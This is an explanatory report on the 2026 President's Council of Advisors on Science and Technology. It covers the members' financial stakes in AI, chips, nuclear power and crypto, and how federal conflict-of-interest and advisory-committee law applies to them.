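R&D World reports that all 13 members of the 2026 council have a financial stake in AI, but it counts almost any business connection as a stake. Eleven members have a clear interest. Seven of them founded, run or used to run large companies that depend on AI for growth: Jensen Huang, Lisa Su, Michael Dell, Mark Zuckerberg, Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz. Marc Andreessen and Fred Ehrsam invest in AI companies, and Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear companies that plan to sell power to data centres.

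The other two fit less well. R&D World describes David Friedberg's company, The Production Board, only as an investment firm for agricultural technology and biotechnology. The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) adds that many of the firm's portfolio companies rely on AI. The project campaigns against corporate influence in government, so its list of members' interests is more useful as a set of leads than as a neutral account. The physicist John Martinis co-founded the quantum computing start-up Qolab and is its chief technology officer, so he also has a business interest, but it depends more on quantum policy than on AI policy.

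R&D World's count leaves out the co-chairs, one of whom is David Sacks. The Revolving Door Project counted at least 449 investments in AI and 20 in crypto in his financial disclosure, even though he and his firm, Craft Ventures, reported selling more than $200 million of crypto holdings when he joined the administration. The number of investments doesn't show their value, and he may have sold some since.

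Five members hold nearly all of the council's known wealth. Bloomberg estimated that Brin, Zuckerberg, Ellison, Dell and Huang were worth a combined $874 billion on 30 March 2026, while Forbes's figures for Catz, Ehrsam, Andreessen and Su added only about $8 billion. In May, the Revolving Door Project put the council's total above $1 trillion. That could be consistent with the March figures, because the project's figures show the five richest members gaining about $210 billion in under six weeks. Much of this wealth is in shares of the members' own companies, so a policy that moved Nvidia's share price by 3% would change Huang's fortune by billions of dollars.

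The table in R&D World's article mistakenly values DeWitte's shares in Oklo, the nuclear company he runs, at $981 million. At the stated price of $45.58, his 11,260,098 shares are worth about $513 million, the figure in the article's own text. The larger figure would fit a share price of about $87, so it may come from an earlier date. PortfolioSavvy's *Jacob DeWitte* (2026), a copy of one of his regulatory filings, shows that he sold shares at $90.29 on 5 January. Oklo's share price halved over the next 12 weeks. The Revolving Door Project's figure of $1.7 billion for DeWitte comes from a Forbes estimate in September 2025.

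The members' companies don't all want the same things from the government:

| Policy decision | Members' companies most affected | What would help them | Where members' interests conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip export controls | Nvidia, AMD | Fewer limits on sales to China | Chip buyers such as Meta, Google and Oracle could get chips sooner if less went abroad |
| State AI laws | Meta, Google, start-ups backed by Andreessen Horowitz | A light national standard that replaces state laws | Large companies can afford to comply with strict rules more easily than start-ups |
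| Power for data centres | Oklo, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, and their customers Meta and Google | Faster permits and federal support for nuclear power | Customers want cheap power from any source |
| Federal computing contracts | Nvidia, Dell, Oracle | More federal spending on computing | Suppliers can compete for the same money |
| Antitrust cases | Meta, Google | Weaker enforcement | Start-ups may want protection from both companies |
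| Crypto rules | Coinbase, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz | Lighter regulation | No obvious conflict |

### Chip export controls

Export controls determine which AI chips Nvidia and AMD may sell to China. The controls affect Nvidia's data-centre business, which brought in about 93% of the company's reported revenue ($107.6 billion of $115.8 billion) in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in China in the same quarter, only about 2% of its revenue, and has since stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China.

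The United States first restricted these chips in 2022. After a summit with Xi Jinping in October 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line. In January 2026 the government began reviewing applications individually. It also imposed a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The Revolving Door Project dates the H200 arrangement to August 2025, but Trump had not yet agreed to allow the sales then.

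The Chinese government is now limiting H200 sales more than the American government is. Washington approved ten Chinese customers, but Beijing has restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne, citing Reuters, reported in November that about 600,000 H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. Looser American rules would bring Nvidia little from this chip unless Beijing also eased its restrictions. Nvidia stands to gain mostly future access to a large market.

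Congress may soon close off part of that market by law. Its leaders plan to add three bills to the annual defence bill, as Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also targets Chinese companies that use chips in overseas data centres remotely.
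- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment.

The first two bills would hurt Nvidia and AMD by limiting their sales or adding to their costs. The limit on remote use could also cost cloud companies money if they have data centres abroad, which may include Oracle and Google. But the MATCH Act could help both chipmakers, because it would slow the Chinese manufacturers that are trying to replace them.

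The bills have a good chance of passing. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures the same day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last the bills needed to join the package.

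AMD broadly shares Nvidia's interest. In September, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. Su also chairs the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which favours narrow export controls and spent over $2.6 million on lobbying in 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project.

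Companies that buy chips have a different interest. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling to China and other countries under arms embargoes. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* quotes the bill's stated aim, that American buyers should not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported the bill and Nvidia opposed it, while Meta and Google had not commented.

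None of the three supporters has a seat on the council. Meta and Google, which do, kept quiet about the bill even though it would have given them the same priority. Amazon and Microsoft also buy chips from Nvidia, so dependence on Nvidia is a weak explanation for that silence. Google designs its own AI chips, so it had less to gain from the bill than Meta did.

In November 2025, White House officials urged Congress to reject the bill to curb Nvidia's exports, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Besides Nvidia, the bill's critics included CSIS, a Washington research institute, which objected that it covered even older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. CSIS argued that these chips posed no threat to national security. So if Huang argues on the council for looser export controls, his advice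 will serve Nvidia, but it won't be wrong for that reason alone.

Chip buyers and sellers still share a strong interest in more AI spending. Just over half of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter, $60.1 billion, came from "hyperscale" customers, the companies with the largest data centres. Its newest system was shipping to Google's and Oracle's cloud businesses, among others, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Brin's and Ellison's companies don't want Nvidia to fail, though they might want cheaper chips or faster delivery.

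### State laws and rules on AI models

Preemption, federal action that displaces state laws, matters most to companies that develop AI models. Without it, Meta and Google would have to follow each state's requirements as well as any federal ones. The council will probably discuss preemption, since Sacks has said he wants the council to promote the president's framework for a national standard.

Andreessen has a similar interest through his investments. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, manages over $90 billion and owns stakes in OpenAI, xAI and the French developer Mistral, according to R&D World. Although neither OpenAI nor xAI has an executive on the council, both have an investor there. Oracle also has a very large contract with OpenAI.

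The cost of state laws to these companies is hard to estimate. The Revolving Door Project reports that Google planned $185 billion of capital spending for 2026, and that Meta planned to spend $600 billion on American infrastructure over three years. Writing safety reports for several states would cost very little by comparison. A law that delayed a new model or restricted how a company could use it might cost much more. Meta, for example, makes most of its money from advertising, and R&D World reports that using AI to rank ads better raised clicks on Facebook ads by 3.5% in one quarter. Limits on automated ad targeting could cost Meta more than rules about chatbots.

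Nvidia's interest is less direct, because state laws on AI models mainly affect its customers, but it would gain if lighter rules led them to build more data centres. In December 2025, Huang urged lawmakers not to let states regulate AI, according to the Revolving Door Project. The following week, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome.

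Most of the business members would probably welcome a national standard, but they could disagree about what it should require. Google and Meta could easily pay for costly mandatory outside testing, while a small start-up might not be able to. Large companies can even benefit from expensive rules that keep new competitors out. A standard with few requirements would suit both large companies and start-ups, so members are most likely to agree on that if they follow their financial interests.

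### Power for data centres

AI data centres use a lot of electricity, and two members run companies that plan to supply it. In January 2026 DeWitte's company, Oklo, announced an agreement with Meta to support a 1.2-gigawatt power campus in Pike County, Ohio. The campus would serve Meta's data centres in the region, including a large AI cluster in New Albany, according to Orrick's *Oklo, Meta Announce Agreement in Support of 1.2 GW Nuclear Energy Development* (2026), a notice from Oklo's law firm. Mumgaard's company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, has agreed to sell Google's parent company 200 megawatts from its first commercial plant, according to the Revolving Door Project. DeWitte and Zuckerberg therefore sit on the council as supplier and customer, and Mumgaard and Brin have a similar relationship.

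Federal policy matters to both nuclear companies because they need permits to build their plants and need AI companies to keep building data centres. When Trump signed an order in May 2025 to speed up the use of advanced reactors, DeWitte was one of five people he invited to stand beside him. The Revolving Door Project reports that Oklo's spending on lobbying rose from $520,000 in 2024 to over $2.4 million in 2025, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright sat on Oklo's board before he took office.

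A slowdown in AI would hurt these companies more than their customers. Meta could cancel a data centre and still have its advertising business, but Oklo's plans depend heavily on new demand for electricity. Commonwealth is making an even longer-term bet. It applied in April 2026 to connect to a major American power grid and hopes to supply electricity in the early 2030s.

The buyers and sellers agree on faster permits but not on everything. Meta and Google want cheap, reliable power and can also buy it from gas, wind or solar plants, so they have little reason to favour subsidies that only help nuclear power. DeWitte and Mumgaard could also compete with each other, since money the government spends on fission isn't available for fusion.

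### Federal computing contracts

Some members' companies also sell to the federal government. In 2025 Dell and Nvidia won a contract to develop a supercomputer for one of the Department of Energy's research centres. That October Huang announced seven more AI supercomputers for the department, including its largest, which Nvidia will build with Oracle. The Revolving Door Project, which lists these deals, also says that Oracle is helping the CIA deploy generative AI. The CIA was Oracle's first customer, and Catz is a trustee of In-Q-Tel, the agency's venture capital arm.

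Of the members' interests, these contracts are the closest to the council's formal duties, which include reviewing federal computing research. The department that buys the supercomputers also funds the council. If the council recommended more spending on scientific computing, Nvidia, Dell and Oracle could all expect to benefit. But university researchers on earlier councils also wanted more computing power, so such a recommendation would not by itself be good evidence of industry influence.

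The companies' private business is probably much larger than their federal AI work, though the price of the Dell and Nvidia contract was not public as of May 2026. Dell began its 2027 fiscal year with more than $43 billion in unfilled orders for AI servers, according to R&D World. Oracle has a five-year, $300 billion computing contract with OpenAI, averaging $60 billion a year. *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026) describes it as one of the deals whose financing has drawn the most scrutiny.

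Oracle therefore depends less on federal purchases than on OpenAI's ability to pay its bills. Any policy that helps OpenAI raise money, get electricity or release products sooner also helps Oracle. At the start of his second term, Trump announced Stargate, a venture in which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank planned to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. Private investors, not the federal government, were to supply the money, but Oracle gained from the president's public support.

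### Antitrust cases and mergers

Meta and Google have both been fighting federal competition lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, lost in a district court in 2025 and appealed in January 2026. *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) notes that Google faced several federal cases when the council's members took their seats. Losing such a case can force a company to sell a business or change how it operates, so having one dropped could be worth more to these companies than any recommendation the council makes.

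The FTC, the Justice Department and the courts decide these cases, and the council has no role in them. Access to the president could still matter, because FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had left open the possibility of dropping the Meta case if Trump told him to, according to the Revolving Door Project. Zuckerberg's friendlier relations with Trump had not ended the case by January, when the FTC decided to appeal.

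Congress could also change antitrust law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, September 2026) reported that senators had tried to exempt some AI activity. An exemption might help AI companies work together, but it would not obviously help Meta in a case about Instagram and WhatsApp.

Andreessen could gain or lose from strict antitrust enforcement. Start-ups in his portfolio compete with Google and Meta, so they could benefit from it. But venture capital firms often make their money when a large company buys a start-up, and strict enforcement can block those purchases.

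Ellison has a large personal stake in a merger that has little to do with AI. Paramount Skydance, which his family controls, was trying to buy Warner Bros. Discovery for $111 billion in May 2026 and needed the Justice Department's approval. The Revolving Door Project says Ellison had personally guaranteed $40.4 billion of the financing. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Sergey Brin join Trump's tech advisory panel* points out that Oracle also gained from the sale of TikTok's American business, which Trump approved by executive order. Ellison therefore has reasons to stay on good terms with the president whatever the council says about AI.

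### Crypto rules

Ehrsam and Andreessen have the most to gain from lighter rules on cryptocurrency. Both sit on the board of Coinbase, the crypto exchange that Ehrsam co-founded. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was an early investor in Coinbase, and Ehrsam still owns about 4% of the company, according to the Revolving Door Project. Ehrsam also co-founded Paradigm, an investment firm with stakes in crypto and AI companies.

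Both men had already benefited from regulators' decisions before they joined the council. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced that it was dropping a lawsuit accusing Coinbase of running an unregistered exchange. In May 2025 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission abandoned its appeal against Kalshi, a prediction market that Paradigm has since backed. A future administration could regulate more strictly, so they would gain more from a favourable law than from further friendly decisions by regulators.

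Paradigm has also supported Kalshi in court against states that want to apply their gambling laws to its sports contracts. Like the AI companies, Ehrsam's firm therefore prefers permissive federal rules to stricter state ones. But crypto was not among the subjects Sacks expected the council to cover.

### Donations and gifts

Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's second inauguration, according to Engadget. Engadget also reports that Google, Meta and Huang helped pay for the ballroom Trump is building at the White House. The White House disclosed Meta's ballroom gift but not the amount, the Revolving Door Project says.

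The project lists several personal donations as well:

- Andreessen gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2024. In 2025 he gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, which supports the AI industry, and $11.9 million to Fairshake, which supports crypto.
- Catz gave $1 million to a pro-Trump committee in 2024.
- Ehrsam gave $1 million to the inauguration and $250,000 to Fairshake.
- Brin gave over $400,000 to the Republican National Committee in May 2025, and DeWitte gave it over $50,000 that November.

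Engadget confirms that Andreessen has donated to committees that support Trump, but the amounts in this list are the campaign group's figures. Dell's largest gift was a $6.25 billion pledge, made with his wife, Susan, in December 2025, to "Trump Accounts", a federal savings programme for children. The money goes to families, but it also helps a programme named after the president.

The inauguration gifts were very small for the companies that made them. At its recent rate of sales, Nvidia takes in $1 million about every 70 seconds. The gifts also do little to explain who got a seat, since Sam Altman gave the same amount and didn't get one. Andreessen's donations are a better guide to what he wants from the government. In 2025 he gave the AI and crypto committees about ten times as much as he had given the pro-Trump committee the year before.

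## Which conflict-of-interest and openness rules apply to the members?

Members of the council may keep their jobs, shares and investments while they serve. Federal ethics law limits only which subjects they may advise the government on, and how strict the limit is depends on each member's legal status. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) covers the council as a whole, requiring a balanced membership and giving the public a right to see much of the council's work.

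### The conflict-of-interest statute

The main rule is 18 U.S.C. 208, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (U.S. Code, 2009), a criminal statute that bars people who work for the executive branch from taking part in certain government matters that could affect their own finances. Unpaid advisers can break it too, because it counts "recommendation" and "the rendering of advice" as taking part.

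Unless an exemption or waiver applies, a member has to stay out of a matter when all of these conditions hold:

1. The member works for the government, even temporarily. The statute names special government employees.
2. The member would take part personally and substantially, in an official role.
3. The subject is a "particular matter", a term that excludes broad policy.
4. The member knows of a financial interest in it. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner or any organisation that the member serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee also count.
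5. The matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on that interest, the test given in the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016).

Violations carry up to a year in prison, or five years if they are wilful.

The fourth condition applies to several members of this council. Lisa Su would have a conflict over AMD's business even if she sold all her AMD shares, because she runs the company. Marc Andreessen and Fred Ehrsam have a conflict over Coinbase's business because both are directors. Jensen Huang's 11 days out of office at Nvidia in November 2026 would have made little difference, because personal shareholdings are enough to create a conflict.

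The third condition causes most of the difficulty. The ethics regulations define a particular matter as one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. Licences, contracts and lawsuits qualify, as do regulations aimed at one industry, but broad policy that affects a large and diverse group does not. For example, the regulations count safety standards for trucks on interstate highways as a particular matter, but not a change in how businesses calculate depreciation for tax.

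Much of what earlier councils recommended, such as more money for research or better science teaching, therefore falls outside the statute. A plan to spread AI through the whole economy would also fall outside it, even if the plan were worth billions of dollars to Nvidia, because the size of a member's gain doesn't matter at this step, only how narrowly the policy is aimed.

The national AI standard that David Sacks wants the council to support would look like a particular matter if it set duties for a handful of companies that build the most advanced models, and Mark Zuckerberg and Sergey Brin would then have a conflict of interest. If it covered every business that uses AI, it would look like broad policy. The council could also give advice so general that the statute doesn't apply, such as urging the president to protect America's lead in chips without mentioning any rule.

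### Special government employees and representatives

Members of advisory committees usually have one of two statuses. A special government employee gives independent expert judgment and must follow the conflict-of-interest statute. A representative member speaks for an outside interest, such as an industry or a trade union, and is not a government employee, so the statute doesn't apply. Nobody expects representatives to be impartial. Other members, who represent opposing interests, are supposed to be the safeguard.

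Executive Order 14177 does not make clear whether this council's members are representatives or special government employees. As printed in the Federal Register, it calls for "distinguished individuals and representatives from sectors outside of the Federal Government". The word "representatives" could refer to the legal category, but a person can come from a sector without being appointed to speak for it. The same sentence also asks for distinguished individuals, and the next asks for "expertise", which special government employees are appointed to provide.

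For Trump's first-term council, the Department of Energy's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Advisory Committee Charter* (2019) stated that all members except the chair "shall be appointed as special Government employees". That charter expired long ago, and it is the only one listed on the Department of Energy page about the council. FACA doesn't allow a committee to meet until the government has filed a charter, so the present council needs its own, and the membership clause should show whether current members are also special Government employees.

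Until then, special government employee is the more likely status, because the first-term council had the same job and the same kind of members. If the White House called the executives representatives, they could advise on anything, including their own companies' licences, but the council would be much harder to defend as balanced, because the technology industry would have 12 representatives and workers, consumers and patients would have none.

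### Exemptions and waivers

A member with a conflict can still take part if an exemption or a waiver covers the conflict. Training material from the Department of Health and Human Services calls 5 C.F.R. 2640.203(g) the most significant exemption for special government employees on advisory committees. It lets them work on a particular matter "of general applicability", such as a rule for a whole industry, when their conflict comes from their outside job. The matter must not have a "special or distinct effect" on them or their employer, other than as part of a class.

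This exemption, one of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014), expressly excludes stock in the member's employer. A salaried professor such as John Martinis could use it to advise on research funding rules that affect all universities, including his own. It does little for founders and chief executives, because most of their wealth is in their companies' shares. Another exemption covers listed shares, but for general matters only up to $25,000 in any one company.

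The executives would therefore need waivers, and the statute provides two kinds. Under section 208(b)(1), an official can decide that a person's interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of their work. That finding would be hard to make about Huang's stake in Nvidia. Under section 208(b)(3), which applies only to special government employees on advisory committees, the official instead reviews the member's financial disclosure report and certifies that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict.

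The second test sets no upper limit on a member's financial interest. A member could own $100 billion of a company's stock and still get a waiver if the government decided that it needed the advice enough. According to notes to the statute, the president has delegated these decisions to the White House counsel for people he appoints to committees like this one. Regulations call for the counsel to consult the Office of Government Ethics where practicable, but the office cannot veto a waiver.

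### A worked example

Suppose the chief executive of a large chip company serves on the council as a special government employee and owns a large amount of the company's stock. The White House asks the council for advice on three subjects.

**Workforce training.** If the council considered a national programme to retrain workers whose jobs AI might change, the chief executive could take part without a waiver. The programme would affect employers and workers throughout the economy, so it would not be a particular matter. This could change if the programme trained only technicians for chip factories, since it would then focus on one industry.

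**A chip export rule.** Next, the council discusses whether the government should let American companies sell a certain class of AI chip to China. This is a particular matter because it focuses on the few companies that make such chips, and a general one because it names no company. The effect on the chief executive's company is direct and predictable. The council only advises, but that doesn't matter because the test depends on the effect of the rule itself.

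The employment exemption might cover the executive's salary, but not if the matter had a "special or distinct effect" on the company, as it easily could if the company dominated the market. The exemption would not cover the stock, so the chief executive must stay out of the discussion or get a section 208(b)(3) waiver first. With a waiver, the executive could legally argue for looser controls and help write the recommendation.

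**One company's licence.** Finally, an official asks the council whether the government should approve one company's application to export chips. If the applicant is the chief executive's own company, the executive has a clear conflict of interest, and the employment exemption does not apply because it covers only general matters. The executive would probably also have to stay out of a rival's application, since the rival could take sales from the executive's company.

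The statute doesn't rule out a waiver even here, but one would be unusual. According to *18 U.S.C. § 208*, an archived guidance page from the Office of Government Ethics, officials often combine a waiver for general policy with a recusal from matters involving specific parties. The council is unlikely to get a request about an export licence anyway, because the Commerce Department decides on those.

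As a representative member, the chief executive could take part in all three discussions. Whatever a member's status, the statute restricts only what the member does in their government role. An executive who left the room during a council discussion of chip exports could still call the president the next day as head of the company. Special government employees may not represent a company before the government in a specific case they also worked on as advisers, but this rule does not stop them from lobbying on general policy.

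### What the public can see

Special government employees on advisory committees have to report their finances so that officials can check for conflicts of interest. The reports usually stay confidential. Public reports are generally for people in senior posts who work more than 60 days in a calendar year, and council members are unlikely to work nearly that many. The confidential form also requires less detail than the public one, since filers list their assets but don't have to give the values.

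Securities law makes some of the members' holdings public. Directors and top executives of listed companies must disclose their holdings and trades in their own companies' shares, so the public can follow Huang's stake in Nvidia or Jacob DeWitte's in Oklo. Investments in private companies are harder to trace. Andreessen and David Friedberg have many, and a confidential report might be the only place where those interests appear together.

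Waivers are more open than disclosure reports. Under section 208, the government must give a copy of a waiver to anyone who asks, though it can remove some information. It doesn't have to announce that a waiver exists, so someone who wanted to know whether Su or Huang had a waiver to advise on chip exports might have to ask the White House. Even then, the waiver need not describe an interest in more detail than the member's disclosure report did.

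### David Sacks's waivers

Sacks's first year in government shows how these rules can work for an investor. Axios' *Elizabeth Warren asks Trump's crypto czar for public disclosures* notes that special government employees like him can keep their financial reports confidential. In March 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Sacks asking him to publish his reports, prove that he had sold the cryptocurrencies Trump wanted for a national reserve, and list any waivers or recusals. Sacks said he had sold all his cryptocurrency before the administration began.

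The White House gave Sacks waivers for crypto and AI. He had sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to the NPR report *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (Michigan Public, 2025). Sacks had also helped to shape the order against state AI laws that Trump signed in December 2025.

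Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous, objective analysis. She compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance", because the government was telling Sacks that it wouldn't prosecute him for what would normally be a crime.

Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold "hundreds of millions of dollars" of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts in his firm's investments. *The New York Times* had investigated his holdings, and a White House spokeswoman told the newspaper that he had dealt with potential conflicts. Sacks's lawyers sent the newspaper threatening letters, but it stood by its reporting.

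The sales count in Sacks's favour, but Clark's objection was to the waivers for what Sacks kept. The ethics office's approval also carries less weight because Trump had fired the office's director in February 2025. Still, Clark's comparison goes a little far, since a waiver covers only the interests and duties it describes, and Congress wrote the waiver provisions into the statute. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and an opponent of Sacks on AI, told NPR that the conflicts worried him less than Sacks's judgment.

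Special government employees were also subject to a 130-day limit. Anyone the government expects to work longer should be a regular employee, who faces much stricter limits on outside work. Officials estimate the days in advance, so someone who unexpectedly exceeds the limit doesn't automatically break the law. Sacks had used up his days by March 2026, but the limit applies to a rolling period, so older days drop out of the count. A few council meetings a year should fit easily within the limit.

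In 2025 Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury, a Democrat from New Mexico, introduced a bill to tighten the ethics rules for special government employees and make more of their paperwork public. They were mainly concerned with Elon Musk, but the bill would also have affected Sacks. It was never likely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

If Sacks now sits on the council as an outside member, he needs a waiver that covers that role. His earlier waivers were for his job as special adviser, and whether they also cover a council seat depends on their wording. As a committee member, he would also qualify for the easier test in section 208(b)(3).

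### Balance and open meetings

FACA requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the job the committee has to do. It also requires that the committee's advice not be "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest". *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989), from ACUS, the federal agency that studies government procedure, quotes both requirements.

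The clause mentions the appointing authority, here Trump, before the special interest, which critics of the council would likely take to be the technology industry. Sacks wants the council to promote Trump's AI framework, which raises a doubt about the council's independence from the White House as well as from industry.

The Act also requires the government to announce meetings in the Federal Register, normally at least 15 days ahead, and to open them to the public unless a legal exception applies, such as the need to discuss classified information. The committee must keep detailed minutes and make its records available, subject to the exceptions in the Freedom of Information Act. The council's 2019 charter also allowed members of the public to speak at meetings or send in comments, and it required a federal official to call or approve every meeting, prepare its agenda and attend it.

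Executive Order 14177 applies the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) only "insofar as" it "may apply" to the council, and gives most of the president's duties under the Act to the Secretary of Energy. Earlier orders used similar language because of long-running doubts about how far Congress can regulate a president's advisers. Past councils have generally followed the Act's procedures, though sometimes barely. For example, the Department of Energy's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2023) announced a closed meeting of Biden's council at the White House for 3 p.m. on 14 September 2023, and appeared in the Federal Register that same day.

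The largest gap in the openness rules concerns subcommittees, where past councils did most of their work. FACA's openness rules generally don't apply to a group that reports only to its parent committee. Trump's order, under which subcommittees provide "preliminary information directly to the PCAST", fits this exception closely. A subcommittee must meet in public if the full council adopts its recommendations without further discussion, but even a short discussion may be enough to avoid that. The 2019 charter did make subcommittee records available to the public on the same terms as the council's own. The conflict-of-interest statute applies to special government employees even in private sessions.

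### Lawsuits over balance

People who think a committee is unbalanced can sue, but they have usually lost. The closest parallel to the 2026 council is the Grace Commission, which Ronald Reagan created to find savings in the federal government. Corporate executives filled its main committee, and the National Anti-Hunger Coalition sued, arguing that no one on it represented people who relied on food programmes. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington found the membership balanced enough for the committee's narrow job of applying business methods to government costs. The courts in that case also accepted that the Federal Advisory Committee Act did not cover the task forces, which did much of the commission's work.

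Later courts disagreed about whether judges should decide such cases at all. When consumer groups challenged a food safety committee in 1989, each of the three judges on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., wrote a separate opinion, and the groups lost. In a 2008 case about trade committees, a federal appeals court in California held that the phrase "fairly balanced" gave judges no usable standard. A federal appeals court in Boston took the opposite view in 2020, when it let scientists challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on who could advise it.

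The best precedent for the council's critics also dates from 2020. Trump had ordered a commission on law enforcement, and his attorney general appointed only people from law enforcement to it. A federal judge in Washington ruled that this violated FACA's requirement for balance, among other parts of the law. The ruling had a modest practical effect, since the commission still published its report, with a notice that the commission had broken the law.

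A suit against the present council could use the same reasoning. Its job is much broader than the Grace Commission's and includes advice on "the American worker", but it has no member from organised labour. The government could reply that the Act requires a balance of views, not of professions, and that executives who buy chips disagree with those who sell them. It would also have a strong procedural defence, because Trump chose these members himself and the statute that people normally use to sue federal agencies doesn't cover the president. A challenge to a closed meeting or a missing document would have a better chance, because the Energy Secretary is responsible for those.

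### The precedent of Eric Schmidt

The same issues came up earlier with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it while investing in AI companies. Executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon also sat on it, including Oracle's Safra Catz, who is now on Trump's council.

Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, reports that Schmidt's financial disclosure ran to 38 pages, far longer than those of the other commissioners. The government withheld all of it when the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), where Winters was a lawyer, asked for the commission's records. Using other sources, Winters lists some of Schmidt's interests, including an early investment in Rebellion Defense, which sold AI to the military, and a 20% stake in the hedge fund founded by David E. Shaw, who had served with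 Schmidt on Obama's science council.

The commission called for much more federal spending on AI, including hundreds of millions of dollars in the 2022 defence act. EPIC wanted binding limits on AI and disliked that advice, so its view that the recommendations served Schmidt's interests is partisan. Many people with no investments in AI also wanted the government to spend more on it.

The commission at first refused to open its meetings to the public, but EPIC sued, and a court ordered it to open both its meetings and its records. The documents EPIC obtained showed who had been advising the commission. They included presentations by outside groups, one of which argued that the United States was falling behind China in adopting AI. Schmidt's financial disclosure, however, stayed secret. A similar suit against the present council would probably also reveal more about its meetings than about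 its members' finances.

### Representative Foushee's letter

Some members of Congress asked for more openness about the council before it had any outside members. On 19 February 2026, Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and 24 other House Democrats wrote to Michael Kratsios and Sacks (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They complained that there were no recent public records of the council's progress or membership, and noted that the administration's review of its 2025 science and technology achievements didn't mention the council. They asked for a formal report on the council's members, projects, planned meetings and achievements.

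Most of the letter argues against cuts to federal research, citing Trump's proposal to reduce total research spending by 22%. It contains no questions about conflicts of interest because there were no appointees at the time.

The White House named the first 13 members five weeks later, which answered the question about membership, though its announcement doesn't link the appointments to that question. The question about meetings took longer to answer. The White House cancelled a council meeting planned for 6 November 2026, according to *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026).

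## What did critics and defenders say about the appointments?

After Trump named members in March 2026, critics shifted their focus from the council's lack of openness to its membership. They objected that executives would advise on rules for their own companies, that the council lacked expertise in important sciences, that no member represented workers or consumers, and that a seat let executives lobby directly.

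### The administration's case

The administration defended its choices mainly by praising the members and restating its goals. David Sacks told Fox Business that Trump "wants to keep the pedal to the metal on everything tech". He also told Bloomberg that the council had "the most star power of any group like this", according to internetunblock's *David Sacks is done as AI czar* (2026), a blog's copy of a news story. In a post that appears in NTD's *Trump Appoints Major Tech Leaders to White House Council* (2026), Michael Kratsios wrote that the council was "rooted in the tradition FDR began in 1933".

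In a statement to the news agency AFP, carried by the Black Belt News Network, Mark Zuckerberg said he was honoured to "work with other industry leaders" to help the United States lead the world in AI. "Industry leaders" describes the council's members more accurately than the White House's phrase, "luminaries in science and technology", and is closer to what critics objected to.

Jensen Huang and Lisa Su both expressed support for the administration before joining the council. The Revolving Door Project quotes Huang telling a 2025 Nvidia conference in Washington that he had come "to inform and to be in service of the president". In July 2025, Su called Trump's AI Action Plan "an excellent blueprint for what it takes for America to lead". Both remarks suggest that Trump chose people who already agreed with him, though neither concerns conflicts of interest.

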